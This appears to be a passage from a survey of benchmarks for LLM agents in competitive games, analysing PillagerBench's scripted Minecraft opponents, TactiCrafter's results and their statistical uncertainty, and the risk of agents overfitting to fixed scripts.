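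Ma and colleagues combined a fast model called JEV, which chose each command from a list, typically in under half a second, with GPT-6 Astra, which updated the overall plan about once a minute. The pair won all four games at Levels 5 to 7, two of them at Level 7, but lost their only game at Level 8. JEV alone failed to beat even Level 2 within 20 minutes. It kept spending on things it could already afford and never saved enough for a second base, whereas GPT-6 Astra's plan could reserve money for one. Ma and colleagues improved other parts of the software at the same time, so planning may not account for the whole difference.

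The same pair did badly in small battles. On 35 maps from SMAC-Hard, a later version of SMAC, it won seven of 105 fights, although it destroyed 38% of the enemy on average. The game waited for every decision, so slow replies were not the cause. In the full game, the software handles much of the work of moving an army, but in these battles JEV chose a separate action for every unit, and nothing stopped several units from wasting their fire on the same target. Beating Level 7 through this interface is therefore good evidence that an agent can manage an economy and choose when to attack, but not that it can control a fight.

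Difficulty levels help when the tested agents differ a lot in ability. In *RTSGAMEBENCH*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in Beyond All Reason, an open-source strategy game with larger battles than StarCraft II. The models played against three levels of the game's computer player, and the game paused while they replied. The table shows win rates in one-on-one games for the four best models and for people using the same interface. Each model played 30 games per level, and people played ten.

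| Player | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 43% | 30% |
| Grok 4.6 | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 67% | 13% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% | 7% | 0% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Five of the eight models won no games at Level 2, although their win rates at Level 1 ranged from 20% to 73%, so a benchmark with only Level 2 would not have distinguished them. Level 1 alone could not have shown that people were better than Gemini. Team games were even harder for the models. With two computer-controlled allies against four computer-controlled enemies at Level 1, Gemini won 17% of its games and no other model won any, while people won every game.

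A difficulty level has a definite meaning only within one version of one game. Ma and colleagues point out that their games used a different version and different starting conditions from TextStarCraft II's, so win rates from the two studies are not directly comparable even at the same level.

### Programs written for one scenario

When a benchmark has its own rules, its designers usually have to write the opponent too, and the script can be very simple. *RuleSmith* (2026) uses a small strategy game between an Empire and a group of Nomads. In the Empire's script, farmers gather resources whenever they can, soldiers attack an enemy next to them or walk towards the nearest one, and the city produces cavalry when it has the resources. A few rules like these can make a much stronger opponent than random play. Two small language models won all their games against random play, but 54% to 78% against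 scripts of this kind.

PillagerBench's scripts are JavaScript programs, one for each player on the team. The benchmark fills in constants from the scenario and runs the programs through Mineflayer when the match begins. The scripted players can take the same actions as an LLM team, but they never wait for a model to reply.

#### The Mushroom War scripts

Four scripts for Mushroom War score points in the same way, with one player on slime and the other mainly on mushrooms. The scripts differ only in how they interfere with the other team.

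| Script | Destroys the other team's mushroom blocks | Places slime in the other team's area |
|---|---|---|
| passive | No | No |
| balanced | Yes | No |
| slimy | No | Yes |
| aggressive | Yes | Yes |

In outline, the passive script looks like this:

```
Slime player:
    repeat until the match ends:
        if there is slime in our area:
            break a slime block

Mushroom player:
    repeat until the match ends:
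        if there is a mushroom block in our area:
            break it and collect any mushrooms
        else if there is slime in our area:
            break a slime block
```

This program does not depend on the score, the time left or the other team's actions, but it still has some defence against sabotage. It treats all slime in its area alike, so its slime player clears the blocks that the slimy script places there as well as those that reappear by themselves.

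#### The Dash & Dine scripts

In Dash & Dine, each script has one or two foods to deliver. To sabotage the other team, a script often replaces a crop with one that its own team can use.

| Script | What its players deliver | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| berries | Both pick sweet berries | Potatoes and beetroots with berry bushes |
| cake_beetroot | One makes cakes; the other makes beetroot soup | Melon and pumpkin stems with beetroots |
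| melon_pumpkin | One harvests melons; the other makes pumpkin pies | Nothing |
| potato_cookie | One bakes potatoes; the other makes cookies from wheat and cocoa beans | Berry bushes with potatoes; carrots with wheat |

None of the scripts uses all three food types that a team may deliver. An LLM team could exploit this by adding a third food that the script leaves alone, so that the team can still score after losing one crop. The scripts can't add a food, so the berries script has no other recipe if the other team removes the bushes.

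Both scenarios also have a do-nothing opponent, whose players only wait. Matches against it show how many points a team can score without interference. PillagerBench uses those scores as a baseline to estimate how much a tested agent's sabotage lowers its opponents' scores.

### When the scripts played each other

Schipper and colleagues also ran the scripts against one another for 40 episodes of Mushroom War and 20 of Dash & Dine, apparently for each pairing. Since no language model is involved, the results help show which plans the rules reward.

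In Mushroom War, the passive script, which ignores the other team, scored the most points. The slimy script scored fewer but had a similar win rate, because its slime held opponents back. The scripts that destroyed mushrooms greatly reduced their opponents' scores but earned few points themselves. Schipper and colleagues suggest that sabotage takes time and gives away the mushrooms that drop. TactiCrafter's o3-mini players had the same problem.

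In Dash & Dine, the berries script scored the most points and had the most effective sabotage and the highest win rate. Sweet berries grow back quickly, and the script replaces other crops with more berry bushes, so it earns points faster as the match goes on. It lost only to potato_cookie, which replaces the bushes with potatoes. The berries script has a direct weakness that none of the other scripts exploits.

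The arena also gives the blue team an advantage when the berries script plays itself, because the berry bushes are closer to the blue side. The published tests put LLM agents on the red team and the scripts on the blue one, so when an agent loses to the berries script, part of the margin may come from the agent's longer walk to the bushes. Playing every match twice, with the teams swapped, would help separate this advantage from the quality of the agent's play.

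### Why "strongest" can be misleading

The berries script has the best overall record, but potato_cookie beats it. Whether these results form a cycle depends on potato_cookie's other matches. For example, if melon_pumpkin beats potato_cookie, the three scripts form a cycle like rock paper scissors, because berries beats melon_pumpkin. If potato_cookie instead beats every other script by small margins, there is no cycle, but either script could be considered the strongest, berries because it has the most wins or potato_cookie because no other script beats it.

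Rating systems such as Elo, which comes from chess, can't represent a cycle. Elo gives each player a single number and predicts that player $i$ will beat player $j$ with probability

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their ratings. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must have a higher rating than C, so Elo predicts that A will usually beat C. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If all three pairs play equally often, the best Elo can do is give all three the same rating. It then predicts an even match every time, although the favourite in each pair actually wins four times out of five.

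An average win rate can still rank the players in a cycle, but the order may depend on which opponents the benchmark includes. Suppose agent X wins 90% of its matches against berries and 40% against each of the other three food scripts, while agent Y wins 30% against berries and 55% against each of the others. X ranks first, averaging 52.5% to Y's 48.8%. Without berries, Y would rank first, with 55% to X's 40%. A benchmark should therefore report the result against each script as well as the average.

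This problem doesn't arise with every set of opponents. Kim and colleagues connected Gemini 3.7 Flash to four different harnesses and ranked the four agents by their results against Beyond All Reason's computer player. Elo ratings from games between the agents put them in the same order. Four agents is a small sample, but the agreement suggests that results against the computer player were a reasonable guide to these agents' relative strength. None of the four was designed to exploit another's plan, whereas potato_cookie destroys what berries depends on.

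Scripts with different weaknesses can also test whether an agent adapts to its opponent, which difficulty levels may miss. An agent might beat a higher level by following its usual plan more efficiently. Against the berries script, it can do better in later matches by noticing which crop the other team depends on and removing it.

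## How matches are scored and what agents have achieved

All of PillagerBench's results come from the two teams' final scores, which Schipper and colleagues average over many matches in four ways. The tested agent always plays red. If it scores $R_i$ points in match $i$ and the blue team scores $B_i$, then over $N$ matches

$$P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\qquad\qquad S=\sigma-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}B_i$$

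$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-B_i)\qquad\qquad W=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i$$

- Points, $P$, is the tested team's average score.
- Sabotage, $S$, is how far the opponent's score falls below $\sigma$, its usual score against a team that does nothing. Schipper and colleagues measured the usual scores beforehand, over 20 matches per pairing.
- Points difference, $D$, is the average margin between the teams.
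- Win rate, $W$, counts a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0.

Suppose an agent beats the slimy script 14–11 in Mushroom War, and this script usually scores 17 against a do-nothing team. For this match, $P$ is 14, $S$ is 17 − 11 = 6, $D$ is 14 − 11 = 3 and $W$ is 1. If the match had ended 14–14, $P$ would still be 14, but $S$ would be 3, $D$ 0 and $W$ ½.

The formulas also imply that $D=P+S-\sigma$, which gives 14 + 6 − 17 = 3 in the example. Scoring a point and denying the opponent a point therefore raise $D$ equally, as they must in a zero-sum model.

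The name "sabotage" is a little misleading, because $S$ includes everything that keeps the opponent below its usual score, including bad luck. In Dash & Dine, a player who digs up potatoes to bake them leaves fewer for the other team, and $S$ includes that loss whether or not the player meant any harm. $S$ can also be negative, since breaking the other team's mushroom blocks can help that team.

The first three measures depend on the number used to divide Dash & Dine scores, which is ten. Dividing by five would give that scenario twice as much weight in the averages. $W$ doesn't depend on this number, but a one-point win counts the same as a 20-point win.

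### The tested systems

The weakest of the three systems acts at random. It repeatedly picks a control primitive or Mineflayer function and fills in its arguments from what is available, such as nearby blocks or inventory items. A simple check removes actions that could not run.

The second system sends GPT-4o a single prompt before each match, asking it to reason step by step and write a program for both players. From the second match on, the prompt includes the previous match's code, errors and chat, so this system can learn too. But it cannot replace a program that fails during play.

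TactiCrafter also runs on GPT-4o, but it divides the work among several prompts. Its tactics module writes a plan of at most six short lines covering what each player should do and under what conditions. In Mushroom War, one line might have Raze harvest mushrooms, then help Ryn with slime once the mushrooms run out. Each player then has its own prompts for writing, criticising and revising code, as described earlier. Two other modules supply information to the tactics module.

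The causal model is a list of actions, each with the items it requires and produces. For example, crafting bread requires wheat and produces bread. GPT-4o drafts the list before the first match, from the scenario description and an explanation of the control primitives. After each match, it adds entries based on the players' chat messages and inventories. A message that a player needs two more wheat to make bread, for instance, shows that bread requires wheat.

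The design comes from Adam, an earlier Minecraft agent that also ran experiments to check each suspected link. Schipper and colleagues left out the experiments because matches are so short. TactiCrafter never deletes an entry, so a mistake can stay on the list indefinitely. In sample lists taken after 20 matches, all of the stated requirements and 94.5% of the stated products were correct. Most of the mistakes, such as omitting the empty buckets left after making a cake, were already in the first draft.

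A larger limitation is that the list covers only items in a player's inventory, so it cannot include the rule that links slime to mushroom regrowth in Mushroom War. TactiCrafter has to get that rule from the scenario description.

The opponent model is a written guess at the other team's tactics. It starts as "unknown", and GPT-4o rewrites it after each match using the other team's chat messages. The tactics module can then plan against the guessed tactics, for example by telling a player to destroy a crop that the opponents rely on.

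### The main results

Each system played the full set of 150 matches. The last column of the table is $P-D$, which gives the opponents' average score.

| System | $P$ | $S$ | $D$ | $W$ | Opponents' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.33 | 0.67 | −13.66 | 0.15 | 14.99 |
| Single prompt | 11.33 | 1.41 | −2.88 | 0.42 | 14.21 |
| TactiCrafter | 13.05 | 1.55 | −1.16 | 0.46 | 14.21 |

TactiCrafter came first on all four measures but won less than half the time. Schipper and colleagues call its win rate low. They note that the scripts cannot adapt, so a better agent that does adapt should be able to at least match them.

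TactiCrafter's lead over the single prompt came entirely from its own points, since opponents averaged 14.21 against both systems. Its slightly higher sabotage score, $S$, seems to come from a difference in the baseline, which is the opponents' usual score. The formula $\sigma=P+S-D$ gives a baseline of 15.62 in the single prompt's results and 15.76 in TactiCrafter's, though the two should be the same because both systems faced the same scripts. The difference of 0.14 equals the gap in $S$.

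The single prompt did well in Mushroom War but fell further behind in Dash & Dine. Schipper and colleagues conclude that TactiCrafter's main advantage is in complex scenarios where the opponent's strategy matters. They may be right, since knowing what the opponents will destroy can help a team choose safer crops, but the results don't rule out another explanation. Dash & Dine also has longer recipes, which give a program more chances to fail, and only TactiCrafter can rewrite a failed program during the match.

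The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the single prompt. In the published description, TactiCrafter's coding prompts include an explanation of the control primitives, but the single prompt's listed inputs do not. If GPT-4o had to write its programs without that explanation, the omission may explain some of the gap.

### How much of the difference could be luck

TactiCrafter's lead of 0.04 in win rate is equivalent to six extra wins in 150 matches. If every match were independent, the standard error of its win rate, a measure of how much the figure would vary between repeats of the whole test, would be

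$$\sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.46\times0.54}{150}}\approx0.041$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 0.08, so the result is consistent with a win rate anywhere from 0.38 to 0.54. The single prompt's 0.42 is well inside that range. Its margin of error is similar, so the margin on the difference between the two is about 0.11. The test therefore cannot show which is better, though both are clearly better than random play.

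The true margin could be a little smaller, because every system plays the same scripts equally often. For example, if both systems always beat the do-nothing opponents, those matches add no uncertainty, and the margin on the difference falls to about 0.09, which is still more than twice the gap between the two systems.

A more serious problem is that the matches are not independent. A team carries its notes through each run of five, so if it writes a bad plan before the first match and keeps it, the five losses all come from one mistake. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models' answers, gives a standard correction for linked results, called the design effect:

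$$1+\rho\,(n-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of results in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. The variance, the square of the standard error, is multiplied by this factor. In PillagerBench, $n$ is 5. If $\rho$ were 0.25, the variance would double and TactiCrafter's margin would rise from 0.08 to 0.11. If the five results in each run were all wins or all losses, $\rho$ would be 1. The test would then amount to 30 independent results, with a margin of 0.18.

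Schipper and colleagues do not report $\rho$. It could be negative if an agent usually corrected its mistakes after a loss, which would shrink the margin. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that allowing for linked questions in language-model tests can more than triple the standard error. With groups of five, the standard error can grow by a factor of at most about 2.2.

Researchers can estimate the effect from match records by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole groups and measuring how much the result varies, as *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does. For PillagerBench, each group would be a run of five matches. But there are only 30 runs per system, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for formulas that correct for grouping. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against simple margin formulas like the one above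 when a test has fewer than a few hundred results. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, gives almost the same range here (0.38 to 0.54), so the links between matches matter more than the choice of formula.

The best remedy is to play more matches. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.04 in win rate would require about 2,400 independent matches per system, or 80 hours of play instead of five. Samples closer to that size are possible in other games. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) ran 1,000 matches between a scripted team and a team that combined a language model's planning with trained neural networks. The scripted team won 51.5% and the other team won 46.4%, but the paper treats the two as statistically equivalent.

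Running the same agent again can also produce a gap of four percentage points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at a set of programming tasks and found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Small differences early in an attempt led the agent to quite different solutions.

The points difference is also inconclusive. Even if the matches were independent, TactiCrafter's lead of 1.72 in $D$ would be clear only if the margins of matches against the same opponent had a standard deviation below about 7.6 points. Schipper and colleagues do not report that standard deviation, but their case study of Dash & Dine suggests that margins vary widely. Two copies of TactiCrafter with the same model and software played each other 20 times. The red team won one match by 26 points, and the blue team won a later one easily.

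### The effect of opponents that do nothing

Thirty of the 150 matches are against do-nothing opponents. An agent that won all of these and lost every other match would have a win rate of 0.20.

If TactiCrafter won all 30, its win rate against the active scripts was

$$\frac{0.46-0.20}{0.80}=0.325$$

This is a lower bound, because if TactiCrafter didn't win some of the easy matches, it must have won more of the others to reach 0.46 overall.

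Random play helps set a rough upper bound on TactiCrafter's win rate against the active scripts. Schipper and colleagues report that random play's win rate was near zero against every active script, so nearly all of its 0.15 came from the do-nothing matches. Its win rate in those must have been about 75%, with ties counting as half. That could happen if it won every do-nothing match in Mushroom War and drew every one 0–0 in Dash & Dine, where random actions are unlikely to produce and deliver any food. If TactiCrafter did at least as well against do-nothing teams, its win rate against the active scripts was at most about (0.46 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 0.39.

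TactiCrafter therefore probably won between a third and two fifths of its matches against teams that were playing. By the same reasoning, the single prompt probably won 28% to 34% of such matches.

The points difference also looks better than it should. Suppose TactiCrafter scored its usual 13 points against the do-nothing teams and they scored almost nothing. Its average margin in the other matches would then be

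$$\frac{-1.16-0.20\times13.05}{0.80}\approx-4.7$$

so it lost to the active scripts by nearly five points on average, instead of the one that the published figure suggests. If it scored more than usual when nobody interfered, the true deficit was larger still.

By contrast, excluding matches against the team that does nothing raises TactiCrafter's sabotage, $S$, from 1.55 to at least 1.9, because that team has no points to lose. The active scripts averaged nearly 20 points when left alone, so TactiCrafter reduced their scores by about a tenth.

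Results against do-nothing teams would be easier to interpret separately, with the overall win rate covering only opponents that try to win.

### Did the extra modules help?

Schipper and colleagues also ran the full benchmark twice more, once without the opponent model and once without the causal model.

Without the opponent model, TactiCrafter's points fell from 13.05 to 11.83 and its points difference from −1.16 to −1.68, but its win rate was almost the same, at 0.45. Its sabotage score rose from 1.55 to 2.32, which is surprising because guessing the opponents' tactics should make them easier to disrupt. Without the causal model, points fell slightly, to 12.80, and the points difference was better than the full system's. The full system had the highest win rate, by a small margin.

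Schipper and colleagues suggest that the extra information may lead TactiCrafter to focus on scoring its own points and defending against sabotage. This fits the averages, but chance could also explain them. A difference of 0.01 in win rate is one and a half matches out of 150. The results do not show that either module helps, but a moderate benefit remains possible.

There are also reasons to expect a small effect. GPT-4o writes the first causal list from information already in the players' coding prompts, so the list adds little until matches reveal something new. The tactics module also sees the previous match's chat log, which may already show what the opponents were doing.

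Neither test removed the tactics module or the ability to revise code during play. The single-prompt system lacks both, along with the other two modules, so comparing it with TactiCrafter cannot show which part made a difference. Changing the model seems to matter about as much as adding all the modules. The single prompt with GPT-4o won more often than TactiCrafter with Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini, although those gaps are also small.

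### When a good plan fails in code

A better plan may not produce a better score, as in the match that red won by 26 points. Blue planned to bake potatoes and harvest sweet berries, which Schipper and colleagues consider a solid strategy. It failed because Blink's program missed the berries and neither player replanted the potatoes. Byte also destroyed the berry bushes and baked only two potatoes.

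These mistakes can all occur without an error message. TactiCrafter's self-criticism might detect them, but not while a program is looping, so the model may be unable to correct them until the next match.

Red's programs worked, and its plan had some protection against sabotage because both players could still harvest carrots and melons after the berry bushes were gone.

Twelve matches later, the code was much better. All four players followed their plans and none wasted time waiting for signals, but Red still lost heavily. Raze attacked the potatoes too late, as described earlier, and could not replant the wheat for bread. Ryn had poor carrot harvests and delivered only five golden carrots. A low score can therefore come from faulty code, a poor choice of food or bad luck. These causes cannot be told apart from the four averages, so Schipper and colleagues had to examine what each player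 did.

### Results from newer models

The published results come from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence of what current models could do. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from its API on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). If that includes the August 2024 version, nobody will be able to repeat the original test through OpenAI afterward.

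There appear to be no published PillagerBench scores for newer models. The front page of Schipper and colleagues' code repository has no leaderboard. *EMIP* (2026), a paper on a platform for groups of agents, lists PillagerBench among earlier work, and Yi and colleagues also cite PillagerBench in their TickingCollabBench paper.

Newer models would probably do better. Faldor and colleagues report that their own team defeated the Ender Dragon, and they mention a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed it on Normal difficulty using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. But faulty code could still decide a two-minute match, since more than a fifth of the Gemini team's programs ended in an error.

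A new test would need to run the single-prompt system with the same model as TactiCrafter. A stronger model might write good programs for both players in one attempt, so the extra modules would help less. But it might also make better use of the modules' notes, which could widen the gap.

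## What results against a fixed opponent show

If a newer model won most of its PillagerBench matches, it might be better at competing, or it might only have learned how eight particular scripts behave. The second case would be overfitting, in which an agent adjusts so closely to what it practised on that it does worse on anything else. Overfitting is a concern in PillagerBench because agents play each script five times in a row and take notes between matches.

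### The case for fixed opponents

Scores against a script can be compared over time. If researchers test two agents a year apart against the same script, in the same version of the game, any difference in scores comes from the agents or from chance. When two improving agents play each other, their win rate doesn't measure how much either has improved. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on simple two-player games such as tic-tac-toe. A model that practised against itself won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own recent versions, while its scores on reasoning tests rose. A model that practised against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which stayed the same, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%.

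Fixed opponents can also reveal failures that self-play hides. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two neural networks trained by playing each other. One network's win rate against a random player rose and then collapsed, but its results against the other network did not reveal the problem. Replacing the other network with a random player in 20% of episodes prevented the collapse.

Practising against a fixed opponent is riskier than testing against one. Liu and colleagues found that models training against fixed opponents stopped improving once they had found strategies that exploited those opponents. They also tested their finished self-play models against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was reasonable because those models had not trained against it. PillagerBench agents, however, practise against the same scripts they are scored against. The scripts are also public, so developers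 can keep adjusting an agent's prompts until it beats them.

### Winning by the script's habits

An agent can beat a script with a tactic that would fail against almost any other opponent. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained networks on a fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. The opponent was the game's own computer player at its highest difficulty. Networks trained with one method attacked and counter-attacked much as people do. Networks trained with another stood near the edge and let the computer player start a two-part attack, whose first blow landed but whose second missed and carried the attacker off the platform. Both kinds of network beat the computer player and earned similar rewards, so a reader could not tell them apart by their scores. Firoiu and colleagues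 thought that neither would challenge even a low-level competitive player.

In some games, agents can win without watching the opponent. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) examined SMAC, a set of small StarCraft II battles against a built-in script, by training networks that knew only how much time had passed and which unit they controlled. These networks could not see the enemy, their allies or their own health, so they could only learn which orders to give at each moment. On several maps, they won as often as networks with normal vision. The blind networks failed to learn to play well at all on only four maps, although networks that could see did much better on many others.

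A memorised routine works when the same units start in the same places and the script responds in much the same way. Ellis and colleagues therefore randomised the units and starting positions but kept the built-in opponent. After this change, the blind networks could not learn a good strategy on any map. In PillagerBench, random growth and random yields make it harder to win by repeating a sequence of moves, but the arena and the scripts stay the same.

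Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SMAC-Hard*, found a weakness in SMAC's script. The script sends its units to the agents' starting position, where some units get stuck if they find nobody to attack. Agents learned to hide first and then kill the enemy units one at a time. Deng and colleagues wrote new scripts without this flaw and used them to test agents that had trained only against the old one. On 12 of 23 maps, agents from all four learning algorithms had a win rate of zero against the new scripts.

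The new scripts may be harder than the old one. On one map, even agents that trained against them never won. But difficulty can't explain every failure. On a map called MMM, agents using the QMIX algorithm won 99% of fights against the new scripts after training against them, and none after training against the old script.

Agents can still learn a transferable skill from a fixed opponent if no easier trick beats it. On three maps, agents control three long-range units against three, four or five enemies that can only fight at close range. A direct attack beats three enemies under the old script, but to beat five, the agents have to keep shooting and backing away. Agents trained with the QPLEX algorithm against the old script won 36% of fights against the new scripts on the three-enemy map and 86% on the five-enemy map. Two other algorithms also did better on the five-enemy map, by a smaller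 margin, but the fourth won no fights there.

Language models can also do well against simple scripts but badly against other opponents. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a 50-round hide-and-seek game in which both players choose between the same two options each round. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. The table shows the average scores of one model trained on the game with reinforcement learning.

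| Opponent | Score as seeker | Score as hider |
|---|---|---|
| A script that repeats a winning choice and switches after a loss | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| A program that models how the other player learns | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

A score of 38.3 means winning about 44 of the 50 rounds, yet the same model lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles.

### PillagerBench's transfer test

The StarCraft networks trained for millions of steps. TactiCrafter's underlying model doesn't change during play, so it can learn only through what it carries over from earlier matches, such as notes and plans. Schipper and colleagues tested how much five matches against one opponent specialize TactiCrafter to that opponent.

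TactiCrafter first played five matches against one script. Schipper and colleagues saved its state, then had it play a sixth match against each script in the scenario, restoring the saved state each time. They ran this test three times with each of the five scripts, including the do-nothing one, as the practice opponent. This gives 15 test matches per scenario against the practice opponent and about 60 against other scripts.

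| Scenario | Sixth opponent | Points, $P$ | Sabotage, $S$ | Points difference, $D$ | Win rate, $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom War | Same | 15.53 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mushroom War | Different | 13.95 | −0.71 | −3.65 | 0.33 |
| Dash & Dine | Same | 11.12 | 5.91 | 2.73 | 0.60 |
| Dash & Dine | Different | 10.32 | 1.94 | −2.04 | 0.44 |
| Average | Same | 13.33 | 3.80 | 1.53 | 0.47 |
| Average | Different | 12.14 | 0.61 | −2.84 | 0.38 |

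On average, TactiCrafter's points difference was 4.4 lower against a different script. About a quarter of this drop came from TactiCrafter scoring less, and the rest came from its opponents scoring more. Practice therefore mainly helped it hold back one particular opponent. In Mushroom War, its sabotage score against a different script was negative, meaning those opponents scored more than they usually did against a team that does nothing.

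Schipper and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of strong adaptation to the opponent. They suggest that adaptation matters less in Mushroom War, because the win rate there was the same against both kinds of opponent. The points gap gives little support for that, since it was 4.0 in Mushroom War and 4.8 in Dash & Dine.

The win rates are too uncertain to settle the question. In Dash & Dine, a win rate of 0.60 means nine wins in 15 matches, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.80. The average gap of 0.09 amounts to fewer than three wins in 30 matches. Matches against the do-nothing team also inflate the win rates. In Mushroom War with a familiar opponent, if TactiCrafter won all three matches against the do-nothing team, it won only about two of the other 12, even though it had just practised against the same scripts.

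The drop against a different script does not by itself show harmful overfitting, because any player who prepares for one opponent will do worse if another turns up without warning. TactiCrafter began the sixth match with an outdated guess about the other team, and it revises that guess only after a match. Overfitting would be harmful if practice left TactiCrafter worse off than no practice. Schipper and colleagues report that its points difference against a different script was still better than in a first match with no experience, so some of what it had learned carried over.

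A longer test would show how much the specialisation harms performance. If TactiCrafter recovered within a match or two of facing the new script, the harm would be small. Its ordinary five-match runs suggest that learning can be uneven. With all three models, the points difference peaked early and then fell sharply. By the last match, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were doing better than in the first, while o3-mini was doing worse.

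### Practice against a copy

Schipper and colleagues also had TactiCrafter play 20 consecutive matches against an identical copy of itself in each scenario, and repeated this three times. After every five matches, they tested the red team's copy once against each script. Each test result is therefore based on about 15 matches.

In Mushroom War, the points difference against the scripts improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 matches of self-play. In Dash & Dine, it fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20 matches. Schipper and colleagues attribute this difference to how much the other team's strategy matters in each game. A Mushroom War team does much the same work against any opponent, so more efficient code helps against all of them. In Dash & Dine, the two copies learn to counter each other's choice of food, which may be useless or harmful against a script that relies on other crops.

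This explanation fits one change in the matches between copies. Right after berry bushes helped the blue team win by a large margin, the red team began destroying them. But each test had so few matches that chance may account for part of the change.

The starting values also make the evidence for carry-over less clear. If they come from TactiCrafter with no experience, as seems likely, five matches against a different script improved its result in Mushroom War from about −8 to −3.65. In Dash & Dine, the same practice lowered its result from about 3 to −2.04, and even practice against the script used in the test left it at 2.73, no better than at the start. The average may therefore combine a gain in one scenario with a loss in the other.

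Schipper and colleagues propose that when TactiCrafter meets an unknown team, it should discard its guess about the opponent but keep its list of what each action requires and produces. It should also leave sabotage out of its plan until it has learned what will work. These changes would probably make it more reliable against unknown teams, but Schipper and colleagues do not report testing them.

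Self-play can leave weaknesses in much stronger agents too. After two weeks of self-play, Firoiu and colleagues' fighting-game network did well against ten ranked players. But one player found that when he crouched at the edge of the stage, the network stopped attacking and eventually fell off the other side. It had trained only against older versions of itself, which had probably never done this.

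### How the chat gives away the plan

TactiCrafter can work out its opponents' plan more easily because the chat shows each control primitive they use. A script that keeps calling the same few functions produces much the same messages in every match, so reading the chat from one match may be enough to learn the script's routine.

Telling a model what its opponent believes can greatly improve its choices. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 chose the best available move in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on a record of earlier rounds. When the researchers told it what the opponent actually believed about its next move, it did so in 96.3%. Asking GPT-5.4 to write down its own estimate of those beliefs did not reliably improve its predictions.

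PillagerBench's chat reveals actions instead of beliefs, so the agent still has to infer some things. But the transfer test can't show whether TactiCrafter would recognise a plan just by watching the other players move and farm. Researchers could test that by repeating the matches with each team's announcements hidden from the other. An opponent that learns might also use the chat to mislead, since agents can write their own messages, whereas a script would do so only if programmed to.

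### Testing with unfamiliar or random scripts

The most direct remedy for overfitting is to hold back some scripts until the final test. Agents can still learn things that help against opponents they haven't met. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 programs, mostly entries in two competitions held in the early 2000s. They trained a neural network to predict the moves of 30 programs, then tested it on the other 13. It predicted 69.1% of moves correctly in games between familiar programs and 55.7% in games between new ones, compared with about 33% for guessing.

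Held-out scripts must differ meaningfully from the ones an agent has practised against. PillagerBench's four active Mushroom War scripts all collect mushrooms in the same way, so an agent that has practised against three of them will find little new in the fourth. The Dash & Dine scripts rely on different foods and would be a better test. Held-out scripts also become familiar once researchers publish them or use them repeatedly. Deng and colleagues used language models to write their StarCraft scripts, which suggests a fairly easy way to make more. A benchmark could keep a public set for comparison with old results and use new scripts to check whether a high score generalises.

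Another remedy is to choose the opponent's script at random for each match. Deng and colleagues tested this with two simple scripts, one that attacked the nearest enemy and one that attacked the weakest. Agents trained with two learning algorithms won almost every fight after training against either script alone. When the script was chosen at random, the two algorithms' win rates were only 37% and 39% after the same amount of training. A badly damaged unit should retreat if the opponent attacks the nearest enemy, but if the opponent attacks the weakest, it should move forward to draw fire while its allies attack. The agents therefore had to work out which script they were facing before they could choose.

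Random choice makes memorising one opponent less useful, but an agent can still overfit to the mixture. Suppose the opponent uses script $j$ with probability $q_j$, and plan $a$ beats that script by $m(a,j)$ points on average. The plan's expected margin is

$$M(a)=\sum_j q_j\,m(a,j)$$

If a scripted opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities, at least one plan has the highest expected margin against it. The agent can repeat that plan predictably, although an opponent that learned might soon find a counter to it. The opponent's random choices also make the results vary more, so researchers need more matches for the same precision.

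### Mixed populations and worst cases

A single trick is less likely to decide the ranking when the opponents are more numerous and varied. Agents can also face many opponents during training. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) trained several agents at once and drew each game's opponent at random from the agents' current and earlier versions.

An agent that does well against a variety of outside opponents can still do poorly against other trained agents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) ranked 20 trained agents in a card game, first against four outside opponents (a random player, a scripted player and two language models) and then in a playoff against one another. The same kind of agent ranked first against all four outside opponents but finished near the bottom of the playoff. It had faced fixed opponents in nearly 60% of its late training games, about twice as often as one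 of its rivals. *Alpha-Kitten* interprets this as a trade-off between beating other trained agents and coping with unfamiliar styles of play. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide which of these strengths they want to measure.

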